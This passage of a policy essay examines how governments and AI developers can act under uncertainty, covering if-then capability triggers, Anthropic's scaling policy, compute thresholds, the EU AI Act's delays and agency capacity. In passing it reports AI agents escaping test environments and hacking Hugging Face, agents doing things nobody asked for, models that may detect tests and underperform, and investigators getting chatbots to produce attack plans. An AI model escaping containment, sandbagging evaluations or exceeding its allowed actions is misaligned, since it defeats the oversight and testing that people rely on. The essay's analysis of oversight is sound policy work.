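New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency and incident reporting too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Anyone who feared that SB 53 would lead to more regulation can point to these laws and to a new bill from Bonta and a state senator that would impose "speed limits" on AI (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). But the hacking of Hugging Face would have given Bonta and the senator a reason to propose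 the bill even without SB 53.

### An observatory or a more resilient society

A chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious would prefer an observatory to rules for speculative harms. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026) argues that such rules can become fixed before anybody understands the harm. They can also prevent the experiments that would show whether the harm is real, so the uncertainty used to justify them persists. Engineers design their products around the rules, and undoing those designs may be harder than repealing the rules. Established companies may welcome rules that keep out competitors.

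The observatory would study how people use a technology and detect harm as it emerges. Evidence from tests and near misses could lead to action before anyone gets hurt. The engineer also accepts preventive measures against failures that have a "credible technical basis", which makes the proposal more reasonable. But much of the dispute remains, because many people who fear an AI disaster think their fear already has such a basis.

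An observatory needs data about how people use the technology, reports of incidents and near misses, a way for the public to raise problems, and experts who can interpret all this. Developers hold most of the data, so a government would probably have to pass process regulation to get it. The observatory also needs to report directly to a body that can quickly order changes to a system or restrict its use. Without that link, better detection would do little good. If the harm arrives all at once and without near misses, even a very good observatory won't help.

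Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distrust estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction, argued for resilience in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work, but they favour policies that would help even if this forecast is wrong. They oppose confining powerful models to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies' security. They would put most defences closer to where attacks arrive. For example, a model asked to draft a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but a mail filter may be able to catch the fraud.

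*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, written with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, takes a similar approach. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) summarises its advice: where nobody can reliably estimate how likely or how bad a harm will be, governments can reduce society's vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading, and keep their ability to adapt. For instance, a water company might put its pumps on a separate network and train staff to run them by hand.

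Staff who can run the pumps by hand are also useful in a flood, so the training isn't wasted if the warning about AI was false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a danger would cause a loss of 100 and the government couldn't respond in time. General preparations cost 5 but save 4 in other emergencies, so their net cost is 1. They would remove 40 of the loss, so they are worth buying if the danger's probability is above 1/40, or 2.5%. The specific measure in the earlier example cost 4 and removed 80, so it needed a probability above 5%. If the government can afford only one of them, it should choose the specific measure once the probability passes 7.5%, because the extra loss it is expected to prevent is then greater than its extra net cost.

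Resilience requires spending money in years when nothing goes wrong, which is hard to defend in a budget. It also requires people who know where the weak points are and enough time to fix them. It only helps with harms that society can recover from, so backup pumps and good hospitals would do little about mirror bacteria in the soil.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would be weakest if serious harm came sooner than they expect. Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms that had adopted AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% by 2025. Adoption grew fast, but most firms were still without AI, which fits the view that organisations change slowly. But slow adoption doesn't prevent harm that a single user or developer can cause. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, all came from one company.

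### Comparing six measures

The table compares six measures for a technology like AI. Staged release means giving a product to a small group first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. A pause stops some kinds of work for a limited time, whereas a ban has no end date.

These are rough judgements, and some would change with the technology. A ban on mirror organisms, for example, would have few drawbacks because hardly anyone needs them. Disclosure and testing provide information with little burden, but they protect people only if someone acts on that information. If a harm would leave no chance to try again and no safe test can rule it out, a government may have to consider a pause or a ban despite the drawbacks.

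| Measure | Cost if the warning is false | Benefit if the warning is true | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Low: staff time and some commercial secrets | Indirect: others learn of the danger sooner | Easy, though nobody can unpublish a document |
| Testing | Low to moderate: fees and some delay | High if the test can detect the danger and a bad result stops the release | Easy |
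| Staged release | Moderate: most users wait longer | High for harms that show up in a small group; low if one user could cause a disaster | Easy to widen access; hard to withdraw a model that people have downloaded |
| Resilience spending | Moderate, but partly repaid in other emergencies | Moderate: limits the damage but seldom prevents it | Easy to stop, but the money is gone |
| Pause | High: delayed benefits, and rivals elsewhere may catch up | High if people use the time to make the technology safer | Easy if it expires automatically |
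| Ban | Very high for a useful technology | Very high if governments can enforce it everywhere that matters | Hard: expertise disperses, and people come to defend the ban |

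## Setting in advance the findings that trigger action

A government that starts with a mild measure, such as disclosure, can decide in advance what finding would make it adopt a stricter one. In AI policy, people call this an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) as a commitment that if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until they are.

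Karnofsky presents this as a compromise. People who expect a dangerous capability within a year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never come. The commitment brings in safeguards soon if the capability comes soon, and requires little more than some testing if it never does. Choosing the trigger takes foresight, because someone has to imagine a danger before they can name a finding that would show it was near. But only present evidence can set off the trigger, so nobody has to rely much on the forecast.

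The two sides still have to agree on a test, and that can be as hard as agreeing on the danger. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to completely rule out a dangerous capability in a model, so people who think the risk is huge and close may find any such commitment too weak. He also thinks the approach suits sudden, preventable disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

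### The parts of a trigger

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a user with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. The developer would have to act if the model would give this person a substantial chance of success, which Karnofsky suggests might mean more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably kept such advice from a determined user, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

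A trigger needs six parts to be usable, and the table applies them to this example. Karnofsky supplies most of the first three, and the details in the last three are illustrative.

| Part | What it settles | Weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What people measure | How often novices with the model complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles making a weapon |
| Threshold | Which result counts | A success rate suggesting that the model is close to giving real help |
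| Action | What must happen | Filters that skilled testers can't get round, and strong security for the model |
| Deadline | By when | Before release, or within 30 days if the model is already on sale |
| Responsible person | Who must act | A named executive |
| Outside check | Who confirms the result | Independent testers who choose their own tests |

The indicator is often the hardest part. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that. A harmless substitute task comes closest, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers can also have human experts play the AI and advise novices by chat, which shows where advice helps most. They can then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests.

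Most tests in 2024 were simpler and used questions easier than the real task, on the reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't do the task itself. Once models pass such a test, it no longer shows how far they are from being dangerous. This has already happened with some tests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguished between its models.

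Each danger needs its own trigger. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that might deserve one.

### How much margin a trigger needs

A trigger set at the dangerous level goes off too late, because the response takes time. Suppose that capability doubles every d months, and that R months pass between the finding and a measure that works. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) in the meantime. If L is the dangerous level, the trigger must therefore lie no higher than

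L / 2^(R/d).

If capability doubles every 4 months and the response takes 12, capability doubles three times during the response, so the trigger must be no higher than one-eighth of the dangerous level. A four-month doubling time is plausible. Leodex's *Anthropic warns AI agents could soon improve themselves without human intervention* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI improvement has been doubling about every four months, instead of every seven. The table gives the highest safe trigger as a share of the dangerous level.

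| Response time | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 74% | 84% |
| 6 months | 35% | 55% | 71% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% | 50% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% | 25% |

Suppose officials assume that capability doubles every seven months and set the trigger at 30% of the dangerous level, but capability actually doubles every four months. The model will reach the dangerous level about seven months after the trigger is reached, five months before the measure takes effect.

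The response time also has to include the wait for the next test. If testers check a model every three months, it may cross the trigger the day after a test. R is then 15 months instead of 12, and the trigger drops to about one-thirteenth.

Tests can also understate a model's ability. The model may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools than it did for the testers, or it may detect the test and underperform. If its real ability could be k times what the test shows, the trigger must be k times lower. With k = 2 and a response time of 15 months, the trigger is about one twenty-seventh of the dangerous level. Tests can overstate ability too, for example when a model has memorised the answers. The measurement problem seems to be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found this for abilities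 that matter to AI research.

A very low trigger increases the chance of a false alarm. At one twenty-seventh of the dangerous level and a four-month doubling time, it would go off about 19 months before the projected danger, and progress might stall in that time. One solution is to use two triggers, a low one for slow, cheap preparations, such as building filters and hiring testers, and a higher one for the restriction itself. If the preparations cut the remaining response time from 12 months to 2, the trigger for the restriction could rise from one-eighth of the dangerous level to about 70%, before any allowance for error.

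The formula depends on steady doubling, which is a poor model in several situations.

- **The indicator has a ceiling.** A test score can't double from 60% to 120%, and one-eighth of a score of 80% has no particular meaning. The formula works better for quantities without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can finish.
- **The danger needs many steps to go right.** A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time completes all ten about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them about 60% of the time. A modest improvement in the parts can make the whole task suddenly feasible.
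- **Progress comes in jumps.** Developers release new models every few months, and one may be several times better than the last. The margin must then cover at least one whole jump.
- **Progress speeds up.** If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before, capability grows about 28-fold in a year instead of eightfold.
- **Progress slows down.** Developers may run short of chips, data or ideas, and a low trigger then imposes costs for a danger that isn't coming.

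Officials should recalculate the margin whenever the trend changes, because a trigger that was low enough when they set it can become too high.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic was one of the first companies to adopt triggers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In the month that version came out, the company turned on stronger protections against people using one of its models to make chemical or biological weapons, though nobody had shown that the model could help a novice make one. It acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

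Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, described what followed in a February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. More than nine months after the safeguards began, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky calls this situation the "grey zone". He now thinks he was mistaken to imagine a single line that companies would cross before they imposed much risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

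A trigger also has to specify who carries the burden of proof. A rule to act unless the developer can show that the risk is low may take effect years before a rule to act once someone shows that the risk is high. The first rule makes sense for safeguards with small downsides, since in the simple model such measures were worth taking at a low probability of danger. A long pause has much larger downsides, and a government that stopped development whenever nobody could prove safety would probably stop it often.

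Karnofsky believes that the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into giving this kind of help. The work required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and a written commitment gave them a common goal. He helped to run the policy, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, which it hadn't noticed at the time. Someone therefore still has to check that a safeguard is running after a trigger has started it.

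The next level of protection was much harder to achieve. People generally understood the old policy to require defences against state-backed thieves once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without pausing development, potentially for years. He also thought that if Anthropic paused alone while the level of risk was unclear, it would mostly look like a false alarm.

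On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy that separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That is a good argument, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic first made the commitment. Deciding in advance is meant to hold people to a decision when it becomes difficult to keep, and Anthropic's commitment failed to do that.

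### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. Under version 3.4, the company can reach it in either of two ways:

- its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost;
- it comes to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of this, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

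Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve by a factor of 9 a year, measured as the combined effect of more computing power and better methods. At double that rate, they would improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under twofold and it wrote that exceeding twofold overall seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)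 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR then tried to measure the acceleration itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times on a combined index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other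 companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

A threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so nobody could tell from the public numbers whether Anthropic had crossed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment and thought Anthropic already had. The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

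On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reached this conclusion from its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, and not from observing the models it already had. The day before the announcement, the company had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model.

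This departs from Karnofsky's compromise, since foresight was used here to set off the trigger as well as to choose it. There is good reason to allow this, because test scores lag behind events. They show how fast research was going when developers built the tested models. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. If capability doubles every few months, waiting to confirm a trend may leave no time to respond.

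The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR couldn't supply these details either. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. The company said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and list what it couldn't discuss, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. A company that wants to rely on forecasts could at least record them with dates, give them to an outside body, and let that body publish later how accurate they were.

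### The six-week delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve security and alignment, which means making models do what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and it planned to wait 14 days before using each new model for research on capabilities.

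*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic during the delay, which didn't apply to its competitors. The estimate comes from a model and could easily be several times too high or too low, but even then the postponement would be short.

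A few days can still be worthwhile if people use the six weeks well, because better security helps whenever the danger arrives. In the margin formula, the benefit would come more from a shorter response time than from slower growth. Yet the delay is a weak example of a trigger. It followed the threshold announcement by twenty days, but the company's published plans for that threshold did not require it, and no published test determines when it ends.

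### The 10^26 line

Governments have mostly used a different kind of trigger, the amount of computing power used to train a model. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. No public model had clearly crossed that threshold, so it was a forecast about which future models would deserve attention. SB 1047 used the same threshold in 2024, alongside a minimum training cost. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California kept the threshold in SB 53 later that year.

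Computing power is a useful indicator because developers can calculate it before training starts, a model can't affect it by recognising a test, and there is little room to argue over the result. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the figure Anthropic uses in its example, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have taken about 4 × 10^24 three years later. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability would have had to fall by a factor of 27.

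Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed in December 2026 that the threshold of 10^26 operations was out of date. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer operations than that to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. If SB 53 counts operations the same way, those models aren't frontier models under the law, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the transparency reports required for new frontier models. It would still have its duties as a large developer if it has trained any model above the threshold. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 used size and cost to pick out the wrong models looks stronger than it did in 2024, although he signed SB 53 with the same threshold.

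Lowering the threshold would cover more of the models that matter, but also many that don't, and legislators would have to keep lowering it. Bommasani and colleagues had warned of this in the report that shaped SB 53. They called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised governments to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating the number. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, but the recommendations don't change it by themselves.

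Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests a better use for it. A government could use each developer's total computing power to decide which developers to watch, and capability tests to decide which of their models need safeguards.

### How triggers fail

Developers sometimes move a threshold as they approach it. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic would have reached the research threshold once a model could fully automate the work of one entry-level researcher. Under version 3.4, the models must be able to replace the entire research staff. Anthropic kept the alternative test of dramatic acceleration and in April 2026 defined it more clearly, a change it said did not significantly alter the policy. Some revision is healthy, because early definitions are often bad. A revision is a warning sign when it comes as results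 near the threshold and makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked, so outsiders can at least see them. A stricter rule would require a company to report its results under both the old and new definitions for a year.

A trigger can also be met without requiring much action. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous levels of capability and possible safeguards, but left the company to match them case by case. Anthropic's plans for its research threshold include ambitious security projects and an "eyes on everything" system that logs critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, well before it declared the threshold met, which is the kind of early preparation the margin formula favours. But in the filing that declared the threshold met, the company was still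 "evaluating the implications". A promised action is too vague if an outsider couldn't tell a month later whether it had happened.

The developer usually runs the tests, though it has the most to lose from a bad result. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. An honest company can make these mistakes, but it has less reason to look for them when the answer is convenient. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with the power to request an outside review hadn't done so for the August report. METR did review part of that report in November, under an agreement that let it see the private version. It is a sign of trouble when nobody outside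 the company chooses any of the tests or sees the unedited results.

Finally, a trigger binds only those who accept it. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. Careful companies may fall behind careless ones without this clause, but including it lets a single careless company release all the others from their commitments. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the October prospectus showed that Anthropic wanted any slowdown beyond admitting outside evaluators to cover the whole industry, which makes its delay the following month a small exception.

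Anthropic has promised to follow its stricter recommendations in some cases where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Like any Stag Hunt, this depends on trust, and rivals that redact their most important evidence give one another little reason to trust. Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough. He thought governments would eventually have to turn the triggers that worked into law, which would probably require international coordination.

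## Building institutions that can respond in time

A legal trigger does little good if the agency responsible can't interpret the test results, lacks the authority to respond, or takes three years to act. Agencies differ widely in these abilities, so a warning that gives one government enough time may come too late for another.

Institutional capacity has four parts, and people can put a rough number on each.

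| Part | What to measure | Sign of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Days between an event inside a company and the institution hearing about it | Officials learn of incidents from the news |
| Expertise | Staff who can design and run their own tests | Nobody can check a developer's figures |
| Authority | Orders the institution could give today, without a new law | Officials can only ask |
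| Speed | Days from warning to working measure in recent cases | Deadlines keep slipping |

An institution can have access to information, trained staff, and the power to order changes, and still respond too late. The US Federal Reserve had all three when it supervised Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank still had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen problems but hadn't got the bank to fix them in time.

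### The pacing problem

The law professor Gary Marchant gave the best-known account of the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He saw two causes. Legislators write laws for existing technology, so the laws go out of date as it changes. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to adjust. If he was right about the second cause, the gap between technology and law would widen even if technology advanced at a steady pace.

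One objection is that governments are often slow by choice. Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, even though the House rejected it the first time. On AI, much of the American government doesn't want to act, and adding agency staff wouldn't change that. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post summarising New York Times reporting, notes that President Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax" and said that regulation would help China.

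Slow procedures such as public consultation and court review can also be a safeguard, because they catch mistakes. In 1976 the American government went from the first swine flu cases to a national vaccination plan in about two months, and a slower process might have avoided a harmful false alarm. These checks matter more when a rule will be hard to remove, as is often the case. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, the governance scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser observe that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision, so rules usually persist even when new evidence counts against them. They still consider it a fallacy that governments get only one chance to regulate AI, since people can change any rule they made.

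Both objections are partly right, but neither removes the problem. A government that decides to act but then can't for three years hasn't chosen the delay. And a long consultation does much more to protect people from a bad ban than from a bad reporting rule, so it makes sense to let officials adopt reporting rules faster.

### Seven years of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 to deal with technologies such as facial recognition. Most of the legal dates in this table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

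| Date | The AI Act | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is less than a year old |
| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act | GPT-4o is two months old |
| February 2025 | The first bans take effect | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |
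| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models take effect | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| April 2026 | The EU is negotiating postponements | Anthropic warns that its Mythos model is too dangerous to release |
| August 2026 | Most other rules take effect and enforcement starts | Companies are investigating agents that left their test environments |

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, are missing from the table because they haven't taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. It has also postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, more than seven years after the Act was proposed. By contrast, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google released four models in the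 seven weeks to mid-November.

The main bottleneck was technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies that found the abilities of the leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, they would grow 16-fold during a 16-month postponement. The harm in this case wouldn't grow as much, because software that unfairly rejects job applicants doesn't become 16 times more unfair when the underlying model improves. The delay would matter much more for dangers that grow with capability, but most of the Act's rules on those are already in force.

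The EU took 39 months to get the rules from proposal to published law, but only about seven to amend them to postpone them. The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of June. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026 according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. So the EU can legislate within a year when the change is narrow and enough governments want it.

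The extra time seems unlikely to help. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has given itself more time without fixing this. Another reason for doubt is that only one standard has been published in three years.

The drafters had tried to make the Act last by regulating uses of AI in general terms rather than particular technologies. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 29 European experts on what would keep such a law up to date. The experts agreed that this would depend more on how the law was implemented and enforced than on its scope or technical details. The panel was small, with at most two people from industry in either round, but the trouble with standards fits its conclusion.

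According to Parekh, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell into a grey zone because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe. Even a fully staffed enforcer would have had trouble with the incident, because the gap was in the law's scope.

### Staff and money

Britain, the United States and the EU each have a public body that studies the most capable AI models.

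| Institution | Money | People | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year before a recent increase | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year | No permanent director | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission, so no comparable figure | More than 125 in 2025; the AI safety unit has about 40 | Can demand information and fine developers of general-purpose models |

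The British figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts the American budget at about an eighth of Britain's. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October the British government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for its institute, about 16 years of funding for the American centre. The money was part of a larger package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

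The American centre started as the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice, and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften its findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

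Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorise $20 million a year for a federal AI security centre. He called his own figure insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. A centre with too few experts is badly placed to work out how many it needs, which is also an evidence dilemma. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government has to start rebuilding its expertise now.

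Legal powers and testing expertise are concentrated in different jurisdictions. Britain has the most testers but depends on developers' goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. If it became a regulator, companies might share less with it than they do now. The EU has the strongest legal powers, but a unit of 40 people would struggle to test every major model independently, particularly at the current rate of releases.

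### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own experts on new technology. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. The office usually set out several policy options without recommending one. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 reports and other studies. One of them, in 1983, found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress barred most private employers from doing so.

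Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to cut government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own spending. The office, which cost about $22 million a year, was an easy target. Critics pointed out that its big assessments could take two years, so some arrived after Congress had voted. They also thought other bodies did similar work, and some conservatives resented the office's sceptical reports on missile defence in the 1980s. Congress stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995, but never repealed the 1972 law.

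It is hard to name a decision that went wrong because the office was gone. Congress could still consult the National Academies and its own research service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, began doing some technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger team for them in 2019. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the GAO's investigators recently posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for attacks. The old office might have gathered useful evidence of this kind. The greater loss was probably its staff's knowledge of both the science and what committees needed to know, which takes years to rebuild.

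The old office would have filled only part of today's gap. It supplied information and expertise but had no authority, and its critics had a point that it was slow. A successor could also be closed, as the old office was. An office that tries to be useful to both parties may have few defenders in either, and a legislature can close it with a single budget.

### What happened when evidence arrived

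In the summer of 2026, governments saw the near misses that many of them had been waiting for, including OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* also mentions escapes by Anthropic, Meta and Google agents. By late September, according to Parekh, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. Many of those episodes may have been trivial, so their number is a poor measure of the danger.

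Times in the table start from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agent was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the attack the week before without knowing whose agent it was, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Response | Time after disclosure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI says it is strengthening containment and investigating with Hugging Face | Same day or soon after |
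| The White House says it is monitoring the incident | 2 days |
| OpenAI gives a fuller account | About 5 weeks |
| President Trump meets the heads of AI companies, which have agreed to a voluntary safety pact | 10 weeks |
| He announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | About 11 weeks |
| Britain announces more money for its institute | 13 weeks |
| The UN secretary-general calls for a global framework | 18 weeks |
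| Britain's prime minister calls for an international agreement on human control | 19 weeks |

The companies acted first. OpenAI had paused training twice by late September, and Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that the company called the incident a "warning shot" to the world. Hugging Face and OpenAI also disclosed the incident themselves. If neither had, it is unclear when any government would have found out.

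Governments were also quick to comment. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, dates the first White House response to 23 July. The later steps were mostly announcements. The administration hasn't said how it will check whether companies keep to the pact, in which the president asked them for "tremendous self-policing". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported the new force in early October. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require an off switch but couldn't attract enough interest, and the chairman of the House committee responsible said a vote on AI legislation probably wouldn't come before 2027.

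At the UN on 23 November, António Guterres asked countries to agree on a framework for AI oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of incidents (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Both proposals could matter, but neither would bind anybody before late 2027.

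None of the steps in the table requires a developer to keep its agents contained, so in early December, four and a half months after the disclosure, the wait for such a requirement was still going on. At the rate McGuire cites, the leading models would have roughly doubled in ability over those months.

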